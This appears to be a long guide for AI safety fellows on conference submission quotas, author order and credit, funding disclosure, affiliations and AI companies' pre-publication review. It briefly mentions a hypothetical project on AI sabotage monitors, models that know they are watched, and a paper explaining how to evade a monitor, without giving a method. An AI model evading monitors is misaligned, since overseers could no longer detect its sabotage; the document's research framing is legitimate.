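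ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows AI assistance if reviewers disclose it and submit their own assessment. Reviewers who submit AI-generated falsehoods, or poor reviews of any kind, may have all their own papers rejected.

NeurIPS begins with a milder penalty. If a reviewer is late, the reviewer and their co-authors cannot see the reviews of their own papers until the reviewer finishes or only two days remain for replies. In 2025, a team could lose the first five days of the rebuttal this way, according to Koniusz, Chen and colleagues in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*. A fellow who needs those days for an extra experiment should find out in advance whether the professor has finished reviewing. NeurIPS makes this easier by telling co-authors which of them are reviewers.

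Koniusz and colleagues describe a submission as a partnership, in which authors who expect prompt and careful reviews should also provide them. Reviewers are in short supply. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that between January and May, submissions rose by 62% to 17,087, while reviewers rose by only 23% to 10,636. Even so, punishing a whole team works best when its members can pressure one another, and a fellow has little power over a senior co-author who ignores reminders.

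### ICLR's limits on submissions

ICLR introduced two quotas for 2027. Each person may be an author of at most 20 submissions, and at most one of those may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, an author needs one accepted paper at a listed venue. The list includes NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, TMLR and the leading conferences in language processing, computer vision, robotics and general AI, but not the main computer security conferences. Authors can ask the chairs to add a venue.

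A "new author" may therefore have years of experience. If a nonprofit researcher has written only forum posts and reports for governments, ICLR treats that person like a first-year student. Safety organizations that avoid conferences now have a practical reason to get at least one paper accepted, because otherwise their senior staff can't qualify a fellow's paper.

The ICLR chairs argue that a beginner may not recognize a common mistake in an experiment or know whether a finding is new. In a fast-growing field, beginners can outnumber the people able to check their work. AI has made this worse by letting people produce "paper-shaped objects" that they can't verify themselves.

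In 2026, about 20% of ICLR submissions had no author on the program committee, the group that reviews papers and oversees the reviewing. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these submissions and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. About 40% of the submissions with no author on the committee had an author who had submitted several such papers, so the new limit would not have affected the other 60%.

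These figures are only a rough guide to the rule's effect. The chairs counted people who had served on the committee, but the quota depends on publications, so an established researcher who didn't review in 2026 would have been counted as a newcomer. The desk-rejection figures are also inconsistent. A quarter of 20% of the conference's 19,525 valid submissions would be nearly 1,000, but ICLR reported only 779 desk rejections in total. The two counts probably use different sets of submissions.

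The chairs acknowledge that teams without a committee member still submit a lot of good work, even though ICLR accepted their papers at half the usual rate. If the chairs' percentages apply to all valid submissions, ICLR accepted roughly 450 papers from these teams, or about one in twelve of its accepted papers.

### Two fellows with three papers

Suppose two program fellows, neither with a publication at a listed venue, write three papers together and submit them all to ICLR 2027. The number of papers the quota allows depends on how many of them have a qualified co-author.

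| Papers with a qualified co-author | Papers that count toward the fellows' limit of one | Papers that survive the quota |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| One | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 1 | 3 |
| All three | 0 | 3 |

Without any qualified co-author, the fellows are two papers over the limit. ICLR flags the excess while collecting abstracts. If the fellows do nothing by the full-paper deadline, ICLR rejects two of the papers at random and may keep the weakest. The fellows should choose the best paper themselves and withdraw the other two before September 25. They could send those to a workshop or save them for ICML in January. ICML had no one-paper limit for newcomers in 2026, though its 2027 rules may differ.

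Each fellow may have one paper without a reviewer, so if one of the three papers has a qualified co-author, the fellows keep that paper and one of the other two. If two papers have qualified co-authors, the fellows keep all three.

The qualified co-author still has to sign up to review, and has to write six reviews if they are on all three papers. Read literally, the rule also requires each fellow to write six reviews, because it covers everyone on three or more submissions and exempts only organizers. ICLR presumably doesn't want reviews from people it considers unqualified, but the fellows should ask the chairs.

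NeurIPS announced its decisions on September 24, the day before ICLR's full-paper deadline. A fellow who received a first acceptance that day might have qualified before the deadline, which would have exempted all three papers. ICLR checks eligibility through OpenReview profiles, but its guidelines don't give a cutoff date for new publications.

The chairs expect the limit to help first-time authors too, because reviewers will have more time for each paper. This is plausible but untested, and the chairs plan to share data on the results. They also admit that the limit will hurt established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with several good papers that earlier reviewers treated badly. The fellows in the example may have checked every result, yet they lose two chances at ICLR because other people submitted unchecked work. Their next main-track deadline is almost four months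 away, and one of them may have run out of funding by then.

The 20-paper limit affects far fewer people. Under 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs doubt that anyone can contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but they worried that introducing a lower limit at short notice would hurt junior researchers, who can't control how many papers their supervisor joins. The limit could still hurt a fellow who writes a paper with a professor. If the professor is on 22 submissions and doesn't withdraw any, ICLR will reject two at random, so the fellow's paper has a 1 in 11 chance of being one of them.

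### Gift authorship

The chairs warn that the newcomer limit encourages gift authorship, in which someone gets credit for a paper they didn't contribute to. In the example, the fellows could get all three papers reviewed by adding a published researcher to two of them. This would be legitimate if the researcher were a mentor who helped design the experiments, but not if they were a program director added only for their publication record. The fellows might also be tempted to leave each other's names off papers they both worked on, which would be equally dishonest.

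ICLR's chairs are looking for such arrangements and have asked people to report them. The paper limit also means that one person can qualify at most 20 papers. Accepting gift authorship is risky too, because the person's name stays on the paper even if ICLR rejects it.

Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has guaranteed a paper a review only if a qualified person agrees to review or help run the process, but that person doesn't have to be an author. They must know the paper and vouch that it is ready for a leading conference, and they can do this for at most two submissions. A mentor could support a fellow's paper this way without being listed as an author.

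In other respects, this system is harder on newcomers than ICLR's. A team that can't find a sponsor enters a lottery, and if it loses, nobody reviews its paper, even if it is the authors' first. This could affect many people, since ACL Rolling Review found that 38% of its May submissions came from authors with no available publication record.

### TMLR's annual budget

TMLR gives each author a yearly submission quota, and a paper with more authors uses less of each author's quota. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow two papers a year for someone who submits only solo papers, and nine for someone whose papers all have nine authors. Reviewers and editors get twice the quota. Every author needs enough quota left for the paper, and a desk-rejected submission still counts against it.

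The formula comes from Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*. Nihar Shah is one of the journal's editors-in-chief. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

f(a) = 1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p)

The number p determines how quickly a paper's count toward each author's limit falls as authors are added. Nine papers with nine authors each must use up the limit of 2, so each must count as 2/9, which makes p about 0.54. A solo paper then counts as 1, a two-author paper as 0.59 and a four-author paper as 0.37. The four people on the monitoring project could submit five papers together in a year. The two fellows' three papers would use 1.78 of each fellow's limit, so TMLR would allow all three, while ICLR would allow only one without a qualified co-author.

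Shah objects to fixed limits like ICLR's because they count a solo paper and a large collaboration equally, and because a senior researcher who reaches the limit blocks junior co-authors. TMLR's rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A mentor who writes separate three-author papers with several pairs of fellows can submit only four a year. The fifth pair has to wait for the new year, even if neither fellow has submitted anything, unless the mentor reviews for TMLR and has the doubled budget. TMLR also stopped taking submissions for about a month in each of the last two winters (TMLR, 2026).

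A discount for extra authors can also reward people for adding names. To prevent this, Shah assumes that the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a) of the credit. If the cost falls at the same rate (p = 1), a lead author gains nothing by adding people who did no work.

TMLR chose to be more generous to large teams, and Shah acknowledges that adding authors can be advantageous when p is below 1. Under this credit model, someone who submits two solo papers earns 2 units of credit, but by adding eight names to every paper, the same person can submit nine papers and earn about 3.2 units. TMLR's authorship rules forbid this, and the eight others would have to use up their whole annual budgets on those papers. But people with no papers of their own to submit would lose little.

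### Funding and attendance

If NeurIPS accepts a joint project's paper, the authors have to disclose certain payments in the final version. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* separates outside support for the research from competing interests, which are the authors' other relevant financial relationships. Disclosures must cover 36 months, which go back to May 2023 for a paper submitted on May 6, 2026, so a fellow may have to remember payments from before the project began.

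| What an author received | Where to declare it |
|---|---|
| A mentorship program's stipend or computing budget for the project | Funding |
| A charity's grant to the nonprofit for this research | Funding |
| Donated hardware or cloud computing from an AI company | Funding |
| Free access to the company's unreleased model | Probably funding, as a form of outside support |
| Earlier consulting for the company whose model the team tested | Competing interests |
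| A signed job offer from that company | Probably competing interests, which include promised payments |
| A salary from the author's stated primary affiliation | No need to list it as a competing interest |

Small amounts of funding count too. NeurIPS doesn't say whether a fellow must trace a stipend back to the mentorship program's own donors. The team could name the program and any donor that paid specifically for the project. Disclosure matters in AI safety because a company may supply the computing for a study of its own model, and might also later hire the fellow who runs the tests. Readers can take these ties into account only if the paper mentions them.

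The statement doesn't disadvantage newcomers during review, since authors add it only after acceptance. The main work is keeping records, so the team should collect the details before the fellow leaves in August.

NeurIPS requires at least one author of each accepted paper to register for the main conference, and a virtual pass isn't enough. If nobody registers and presents the paper in person, NeurIPS may revoke the paper's published status. One student author per paper can be nominated for financial aid. The student on a joint project could therefore apply, but a fellow who isn't enrolled at a university would need another source of money.

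## How is credit divided between academics, mentors and safety organizations?

Conferences set a deadline for finalizing the author list, but the authors decide the order of names. In a joint project, the order can matter almost as much as being listed, and two people may need the same position.

### What an author's position signals

In machine learning, the first author is by custom the person who did the most work, and the last author is the person who supervised it. The others are listed in between, usually from the largest contribution to the smallest. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) describes the same custom in those two fields and calls it "sentinel" ordering.

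The custom for ordering authors seems to match who does the writing. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) estimated each author's share of the writing by counting unique macros, the shorthand commands that researchers define in the typesetting system LaTeX. In 76,749 computer science papers, first authors wrote the most, and the amount fell with each later position. In 1,194 economics papers, which usually list names alphabetically, the shares were fairly even. A later version of the study, *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025), covered 411,808 papers and found that in large teams the last author writes more than the middle authors. Macros only show who wrote the text, so a fellow who ran every experiment but wrote one paragraph would look like a minor contributor.

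Teams can also mark people as equal contributors, most often as shared first authors. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026) counted these labels in biomedicine. About 38% of the labeled authors were at or very near the front of the list, and a smaller group was near the end, where the label usually means shared senior authorship. One name still has to come first, and if it is the fellow's, other researchers will cite the paper by that name and include the student only in "et al."

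Listing authors alphabetically avoids arguments over order, but readers can't tell from it who did what. They also need to know that the order is alphabetical. Handfield and Zollman (2025), in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, note that their own names "may or may not be listed in alphabetical order". They add that readers may give earlier names more credit even in fields where the order means nothing.

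An organizational byline, which names no individuals, suits a company's system card or a nonprofit's evaluation report because readers mainly want to know which organization is responsible for the findings. A fellow benefits little from it unless the document lists contributors separately, and the main conference tracks require individual authors.

### What the same list is worth to each author

Suppose the student's supervisor, a professor, has joined the monitoring project. The paper lists the fellow and the student as shared first authors, followed by the company researcher, the professor and the nonprofit mentor.

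| Author | Position | Probable value |
|---|---|---|
| Program fellow | Shared first, named first | High, because employers can see who led the work and the paper carries the fellow's name |
| PhD student | Shared first, named second | High if the thesis committee accepts shared first authorship, much lower if it doesn't |
| Company researcher | Middle | Modest, since colleagues already know what the researcher did |
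| Professor | Second to last | Modest, because a tenure committee will look for papers the professor supervised |
| Nonprofit mentor | Last | Some credit for supervision, though the nonprofit gains more from having its name on a finding people use |

The fellow and the student both need to be first author. The student should ask the thesis committee in June about shared first authorship, while the plan can still change.

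The team can also choose a different lead author for each output. The workshop paper will mostly report the fellow's summer experiments, so the fellow can lead it. The student can lead the full paper if they run the baselines and write it. Each author order would then reflect the work done, and both would be lead author on a paper.

SPAR tells potential mentors that they will expand their research output, so credit for papers is part of what it offers mentors too. But a mentor with many fellows needs each extra paper less, and can be more flexible about author order than a fellow with only one paper. Neel Nanda, for example, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS.

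### When would an author rather publish alone?

Handfield and Zollman use a mathematical model to ask when authorship customs stop people from publishing together. Two researchers, Junior and Senior, know what share of the work each contributed, and the shares add up to 1. A joint paper is worth 1 + ĉ, where ĉ is the value added by combining their work. If either refuses to publish jointly, each publishes separately and gets credit equal to their share. Readers of a joint paper can't see the true shares, so they divide the credit using the author order and what they expected of each person.

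Under a fixed order, Junior always comes first. Readers can't infer from the order who did more, so Junior gets credit of μ(1 + ĉ), where μ is the share they expected from Junior. Under a contribution order, whoever did more comes first. If readers think Junior and Senior are equally likely to have done more, the first author gets b(1 + ĉ), where b is the average share of the larger contributor, and the second author gets (1 − b)(1 + ĉ).

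One of the paper's illustrations assumes that readers expect equal shares and that ĉ is 0.3. Under the fixed order, each author gets 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65, so anyone who did more than 65% of the work would rather publish alone. The illustration also assumes that the possible splits follow a symmetrical, hump-shaped curve (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2), which makes b about 0.69, so the contribution order gives the first author 0.89 and the second 0.41.

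| True split | Fixed order | Contribution order |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | Both agree to publish together | The second author refuses (0.45 alone, 0.41 together) |
| 70% and 30% | The main contributor refuses (0.70 alone, 0.65 together) | Both agree to publish together |
| 95% and 5% | The main contributor refuses (0.95 alone, 0.65 together) | The main contributor refuses (0.95 alone, 0.89 together) |

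Handfield and Zollman call the 70% author's problem "main contributor resentment" and the 45% author's problem "second contributor resentment". In their abstract, they attribute both to author orders that ignore contribution. In their model, however, second contributor resentment appears only when the order reflects contribution, because being listed second makes a small difference look large. Across all possible splits in this example, the collaboration fails about 56% of the time under the fixed order and 34% under the contribution order.

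The contribution order also did better in most of the other cases they tried. The fixed order did slightly better in some cases where collaboration was fairly valuable and everyone expected very unequal contributions. A full-time fellow and a mentor who gives an hour a week fit that description, so the usual order of fellow first and mentor last may cause few problems. The order of the fellow and the student is a greater concern because they may do similar amounts of work.

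The paper also models how these customs arise. Junior and Senior each propose a rule for author order before starting, and the collaboration fails only if Junior insists on always being first and Senior insists on ordering by contribution. Over time, researchers adopt the proposals that bring them more credit. Junior-first customs are more likely to develop where senior researchers lose more from failed collaborations, because the senior researchers then adapt faster and give way. Mentors with many projects might be in that position. But a fellow with one summer to produce a paper also has a lot to lose, and the model can't show which pressure is stronger in AI safety.

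The paper has no data on how safety researchers behave, and its numbers come from assumptions. It leaves out larger teams, equal-contribution labels and contribution statements. It also assumes that each researcher can publish their share alone, which is often untrue in joint projects. The fellow may be unable to test the company's model without the company researcher, and the mentor needs someone to run the experiments before the idea can become a paper. Researchers in that position may accept a bad deal and then refuse to work together again, which the paper's model doesn't cover.

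### Who made a significant contribution?

ICML says the authors should be "exactly those individuals who made a significant contribution to the research", but it doesn't define "significant". Under this rule, a team can't add a friend for minor help or leave off someone who made a significant contribution. The team thanks other helpers in the final version of the paper.

MIT advises that authors should have contributed significantly to the idea, design, execution or analysis, should have taken part in the writing, and should be prepared to take responsibility for the work.

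Hours are a poor measure of what a **mentor who supplied the idea and an hour a week** contributed. The mentor spends 12 hours on a 12-week project, compared with a full-time fellow's 480, but Handfield and Zollman define a contribution as the share of credit that fully informed researchers would assign, which can depend on originality as well as time. A mentor who proposed the specific question of how models behave when they know about a monitor, and helped choose the tests each week, meets ICML's standard, but one who only suggested studying monitoring probably doesn't. Under MIT's advice, the mentor would also have to work on the draft.

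Hours can also overstate a mentor's contribution. According to SPAR's 2025 *Mentor* listing, mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, so a mentor could put in more time than a part-time mentee, even if the mentee ran every experiment.

A **professor who joined for the write-up** deserves authorship if they changed what the paper claims, for instance by noticing that the evidence supports a narrower conclusion and working out the analysis to test it. Correcting the grammar isn't enough, and neither is having the publication record that a conference requires of a reviewer. Writing the related-work section is a harder case. ICML requires a submission to be written entirely by its authors, so the team can't have the professor write that section and then only thank them. It should either include the professor as an author, if the contribution is significant enough, or write the section itself.

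The professor may also expect the last place in the author list because the lab pays the student. *Authorship and Roles Guidelines*, from the CSMaP research center at New York University, uses that position partly to recognize the senior researchers who run the center's infrastructure. However, running a lab alone doesn't meet ICML's authorship standard. If the professor and the nonprofit mentor both supervised the research, the team can label them co-senior authors.

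A fellow who built the experiments but left before the rebuttal is still an author, and may deserve to be listed first. ICML requires every co-author to see and approve the final version, so someone has to be able to reach the fellow. ICLR fixes the author order before reviews arrive, so a student who runs the extra tests in November can't move up the list, but the contribution statement can record that work.

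Neuromatch's *Publication and Presentation Policy*, which covers a program on AI sentience, suggests thanking participants who helped early on but didn't finish the project. This applies to people who don't qualify as authors. A team shouldn't use it to demote someone whose funding ran out after they produced the main result.

A **research manager** usually belongs in the acknowledgments, but MATS says its managers also help with research strategy. A manager who designed a control experiment that the paper depends on has done research, and the team should consider adding them as an author before the author list is final.

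Paying for compute doesn't qualify a funder for authorship. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $60,000 over four months. That may be the project's largest expense, but it belongs in the funding disclosure. An Anthropic researcher who proposed the question and helped design the tests would qualify, and an engineer who built software that the experiments depended on might too.

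Credit may be hardest to assign when a forum commenter's reply changes the result. Suppose a reader of the September post notices that the sabotage transcripts are longer than the harmless ones, so the monitor may just be detecting length. The team reruns the test and the effect shrinks by half. For a single good objection, however important, the team would normally thank the commenter by name in the final version. If the commenter also designed the new test and analyzed the results, that looks like a significant contribution. After the author list closes, the team can thank the commenter or invite them to lead a follow-up.

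Outsiders can also get credit for their own work. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) studies how language models represent pain. Its third version cites other researchers who reanalyzed the paper's released code and logs and reached similar conclusions, and it directs readers to a separate heading for these replications. Citing a commenter's own write-up can help the commenter more than a line of thanks, because it leads readers to work that the commenter can show an employer.

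### Generosity and contribution statements

In *Collaboration & Credit Principles* (2019), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, advises teams to err on the side of sharing credit. He would probably add people more readily than ICML would. He argues that leaving out someone who deserves credit often does more harm than including someone who doesn't, and that people treated generously are more willing to help again. He knew of several cases in which collaborations ended or people left teams over hurt feelings about credit.

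Olah's advice to be generous with credit is harder to follow in the byline than in the rest of the paper. Authors can't add a name out of generosity if the conference limits authorship to significant contributors, and only one person can be listed first. The acknowledgments have no such limits. Olah suggests thanking everyone with whom the authors remember having a significant conversation about the research, and keeping a running list so that nobody is forgotten.

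The essay also recommends making one person responsible for asking everyone who could plausibly be an author, or who might feel they should be, even if the rest of the team disagrees. It recommends labeling each draft "author order not finalized" until the team has decided, so that the order in which someone first typed the names doesn't look final and everyone is reminded to discuss it.

The team should agree on a contribution statement before it discusses author order. People often care most about getting credit for a particular thing they did, and a statement can list every such contribution. Writing it also reminds each author how much the others did, which helps because people tend to overestimate their own share. The monitoring team would write its statement in September and add it to the paper after acceptance, to keep the submission anonymous.

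Recent papers show how much a statement can add:

- Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented the safety features of 30 AI agents. Leon Staufer comes first, followed by six equal contributors in random order and two co-senior authors. The statement explains that Staufer led the project and that the senior authors supervised it and helped write the paper. It also shows that Yawen Duan led the work on Chinese agents, which nobody could tell from a random order. The other five equal contributors share one general description.
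- Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, divide contributors into a core team, people who analyzed logs, and collaborators. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan conceived the project, while Peter Kirgis and Andrew Schwartz built the agents. The core team takes full responsibility for the paper, so readers know whom to ask about an error.
- *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) goes further and says who drafted which sections and who built the interactive figures. It has a separate heading for project management and mentorship, which names the main point of contact for three of the contributors.

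The third approach would help a fellow most, because an employer could match the fellow's claims to particular parts of the paper. Apart Research's *Authorship Contribution Guidelines* make the same case for middle authors, who may have built all the infrastructure for a project but have nothing to link to on a CV as proof. Apart, which runs a safety research fellowship, therefore includes a contribution section on its own website even when the venue doesn't require one.

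Neuromatch recommends CRediT, a standard list of roles such as methodology, software and writing. Standard roles make papers easier to compare but give less detail about what each person did. Authors also write their own contribution statements, and Handfield and Zollman warn that mandatory statements can turn into box-ticking. A professor who contributed very little can still appear under "supervision".

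### Affiliations, and who counts the paper

MIT advises authors to list the institution they belonged to when they did the research as their affiliation, even if they have since moved. By that standard, a fellow should list the mentorship program, and also a university if they were working there at the time.

Programs differ on whether researchers must list them as an affiliation. Apart Research requires its fellows to list it as at least a secondary affiliation on papers that come directly from its projects. Neuromatch only encourages this, and lets people without another institution list the program alone. *The Pain Axis* lists Valen Tagliabue as a fellow of the Future Impact Group. By contrast, Staufer and colleagues mention MATS only in their acknowledgments, where they thank it for stipends to two authors and for a research manager's help. Their byline lists those two authors under the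 universities of Cambridge and Pennsylvania.

Readers who look only at that byline would miss the program's role. They could also mistake a fellow listed under "Anthropic" for an employee. Anthropic said in its first call for fellows that they would not officially be its employees, so "Anthropic Fellows Program" would be a more accurate affiliation than "Anthropic" alone.

Affiliations don't show who paid for the research. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* separately declares that Coefficient Giving supported one contributor, Linda Linsefors. Neuromatch's suggested acknowledgment names both its AI sentience program and the program's donor, Longview Philanthropy. This is a sensible model for fellows who aren't sure whether to acknowledge their program's donor as well as the program.

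Several organizations can count the same paper as their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* has authors from eight institutions and support from MATS, so it could appear in nine organizations' records. Each record would be accurate, but adding them up would count the paper nine times.

Programs use these records to attract applicants and money. MATS advertises that its participants' papers have more than 12,300 citations, and Apart Research cited its publication record when asking donors to support its 2024 fellowship. Neuromatch asks participants to report submitted and accepted papers, partly to track its results. The tracker used for MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* records papers and citations for each fellow, so a paper by two fellows counts for both.

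A program's publication count rises by one whether a fellow is listed first or fifth, but the fellow's job prospects may depend on the difference. Anthropic originally wanted every fellow in its program to produce a first-author or co-first-author paper. It now reports that over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work from the program, but this figure doesn't show how many of them led the work. A donor comparing programs should ask how many first-author papers each produced and what the program provided, since a program can list a paper whether it funded a summer's salary or gave a few hours of advice.

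### What to put in writing

MATS's pages for applicants don't set a rule for author order, so the team has to make its own. Brown University recommends discussing the principles openly, making an agreement early in the writing of each manuscript, and revising it as people's contributions change. MIT suggests deciding before the project starts how to handle disagreements, and confirming everyone's affiliations and funding. The Doss-Gollin Lab, an academic research group, uses a written "paper contract" to start these conversations.

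The monitoring team could fit its agreement on one page:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who leads each output? | The fellow leads the workshop paper and the mentor leads the forum post. The student leads the conference paper if the student runs the baselines and writes the full draft |
| What makes a newcomer an author? | Designing or running an analysis that the paper relies on, or doing comparable work on its argument |
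| What happens if someone leaves? | They keep credit for what they did, leave a personal email address and agree to read the final draft |
| When does the team review the order? | In mid-July, and again by September 11, a week before ICLR closes the author list |
| Who is the corresponding author? | The professor, whose email address should still work after the fellow and the student have left |
| Which affiliations and funders will the paper name? | Each person's employer or university, the fellow's program, and any donor that paid for the project |
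| Who helps with a dispute? | A respected researcher outside the project whom everyone has accepted in advance |

The corresponding author answers readers' emails and, under University of Rochester guidance, is also responsible for communicating with the publisher and usually for making sure that the disclosures and contribution statement are complete. In a joint project, that includes collecting funding details from people who work for different employers.

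Disputes are also harder to resolve when the authors work for different organizations. Olah suggests taking them to the lowest-ranking manager everyone involved shares, or to a respected independent researcher. The student, the fellow and the company researcher have no manager in common, so the team needs an independent researcher. The mentor can't fill that role because they can't be neutral about their own place on the author list.

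The fellow is in the weakest position to raise questions about credit, because by August they may need the mentor's endorsement for an extension and be reluctant to argue about a byline. The program's research manager could instead put authorship on the agenda of a project meeting in June.

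## How does company review affect joint work with AI labs?

One author on the monitoring team works for the company whose model the team is testing, so the team may still need the company's permission to publish in September, even if it settles author order in June. The company may want to review the draft, request changes, or delay or stop publication. Its power to do so depends on what it provides to the team, which could be a co-author, a fellowship, money or access to a model.

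### Four kinds of involvement

**When a company employee is a co-author**, the company has the most control over the paper, even if nobody else on the team has signed anything. Employees generally need their employer's permission to publish their work, and ICML requires every co-author to approve the final version. If the company refuses, the other authors can't submit the joint paper either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published their rules for employees' own papers, so most of the evidence about those rules comes from current and former staff.

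The same review may apply when company staff supervise a fellow in an independent program. MATS doesn't mention it when describing the projects that Anthropic researchers lead, so a fellow should ask the mentor about it in the first week.

**A company-run fellowship** can avoid some of the problem by keeping fellows away from secrets. According to Anthropic's job listing, its fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs, and the company wants them to produce public work, such as a paper. OpenAI (2026) has similar plans for its first Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 14 to February 5. Fellows get API credits but no access to internal systems, and are expected to produce a substantial paper, benchmark or dataset. Neither company's announcement states who approves a fellow's draft. The mentors are employees and may be co-authors, so applicants should ask for the written terms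 before accepting.

Company funding without special access can leave researchers almost free to publish. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers up to $1 million per project in return for an interim update and a final report. OpenAI encourages grantees to publish but doesn't require it, and it wants findings people can trust, whether or not they favor AI companies. It doesn't claim a right to approve papers, although grantees may have to sign an agreement with further terms.

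OpenAI wants more control when it also provides data. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced an Economic Research Exchange that pays $25,000 per project, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant. Economists can analyze approved usage data under a nondisclosure agreement. They control the design and analysis, but they have to share intermediate findings and publish through an agreed "review path". OpenAI's stated reasons are accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Providing "appropriate context" could mean adding a missing limitation or softening an unwelcome result. OpenAI sets no time limit for its review.

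**Access to a model** usually involves no review if the model is already public. Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API and doesn't ask to see drafts. It asks researchers to report security problems, and it may act to protect users if a paper concerns security or misuse. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the policy part of every API customer's contract. OpenAI also refers researchers to the policy when they apply for free credits. Anthropic has a similar credit program that excludes nonpublic models.

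The terms for access to unreleased models vary. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) let safety researchers try models such as o3-mini before launch. The terms banned researchers from training other models on the outputs but didn't add a requirement to submit papers for approval.

Organizations that formally assess a model before its release accept much stricter terms. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from their contracts. Testers need written approval before publishing, and OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A model version counts as nonpublic if OpenAI hasn't released it by the proposed publication date, so results from an early version can stay confidential after the finished model launches. Another excerpt exempts academic papers about publicly released versions from confidentiality, and ends the duty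 of confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets.

These contracts can complicate a joint project because testers can't share confidential information with others, and one excerpt defines the agreement's own terms as confidential. A nonprofit mentor who has signed such a contract may be unable to show the student the results, or even explain what the company is allowed to cut. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the METR researchers directly involved may know about a nonpublic model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on nonpublic information, so access can limit what a mentor writes on a forum.

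METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and nonpublic information but had no right to approve the public report. They could redact their own nonpublic information and saw a draft a week before the planned publication date. Until they approved the nonpublic information METR would use, they could also leave the project without anyone announcing it.

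METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with the AI companies it works with and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A company can evidently influence a report even if it has no veto, because the evaluator hopes to work with it again.

| Arrangement | What the company sees before publication | Can it require changes? | Can it delay or stop publication? |
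|---|---|---|---|
| Employee co-author | The draft | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic or OpenAI fellowship | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly |
| OpenAI teen research grant | An interim update and a final report | Not under the published terms | Not under the published terms |
| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | Interim findings and planned publications | Probably, through the review path | Possibly; OpenAI gives no time limit |
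| Public API | Nothing | No | No |
| OpenAI testing contract | The draft | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes |
| METR's 2026 arrangement | A draft, one week ahead | Only by redacting its own nonpublic facts | No, but it could withdraw earlier |

### Reasons for review

Companies have good reasons to check some papers. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, didn't always agree with its publication review but still thought some limits on publishing in industry were reasonable, according to a passage quoted in *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*.

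Protecting trade secrets is the least controversial reason for a company to cut text from a joint paper. A sentence about how the company trained its model could save a competitor months of work. Academics can usually accept losing that sentence, unless readers need it to understand or repeat the experiment. Cases are harder when the company calls a result a secret. For example, an embarrassing failure rate is confidential until someone publishes it, but it doesn't help a competitor build anything.

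A company may also want to apply for a patent before the paper is published, because in many countries an inventor can lose the right to a patent by publishing the invention. Filing requires a short delay and no change to the findings, so academics mainly object when the delay continues after the company has filed.

Security can justify a delay too. If the monitoring paper explains how to evade a monitor that the company uses, an attacker could use the method before the company fixes the monitor. The two sides can agree on a publication date that leaves time for a fix. Without a date, the company could hold the paper for as long as it neglects the problem, and other organizations with a similar monitor wouldn't know they were exposed.

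Some details remain dangerous after any fix. For example, OpenAI has asked experts to try biological scenarios on models that answer even harmful requests, and nobody should publish a useful answer about making a pathogen. This is a problem for academics because peer reviewers can't judge answers they can't see. Authors can leave out the answers and describe how they scored them, but reviewers then have to take more on trust.

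The company's lawyers check a paper for personal data, breaches of contract and statements that someone could use in a lawsuit. Removing a user's private conversation protects the user, but an academic has good reason to resist removing evidence that the company knew about a danger, because that would protect the company while leaving people at risk of harm.

Reputation is the most disputed reason for a company to restrict publication. A company can argue that newspapers will mistake an artificial stress test for a description of its product, or treat an employee's paper as an official statement. Both are real risks, and clearer writing reduces them. But if a company approves flattering results and blocks unflattering ones, the published research will be misleading even if every paper is accurate.

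### What staff have said about Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026).

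ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, drawing on the same report, adds that DeepMind had stopped some papers completely and restricted comparisons that made Gemini look bad and sensitive information about its Gemini models. In some cases it also blocked papers about weaknesses in other AI systems, to avoid seeming hostile. One researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer".

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field. This is compatible with the scientists' account, since a company can publish many papers and still hold back particular ones.

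The accounts of seven people with inside knowledge are good evidence that DeepMind's rules became stricter, but they don't show how many papers it stopped or whether it treated safety research worse than other work. DeepMind still publishes some safety research. Google DeepMind's *Publications* lists tests for scheming released in May 2026 and an evaluation of models' stealth and awareness of their situation from July.

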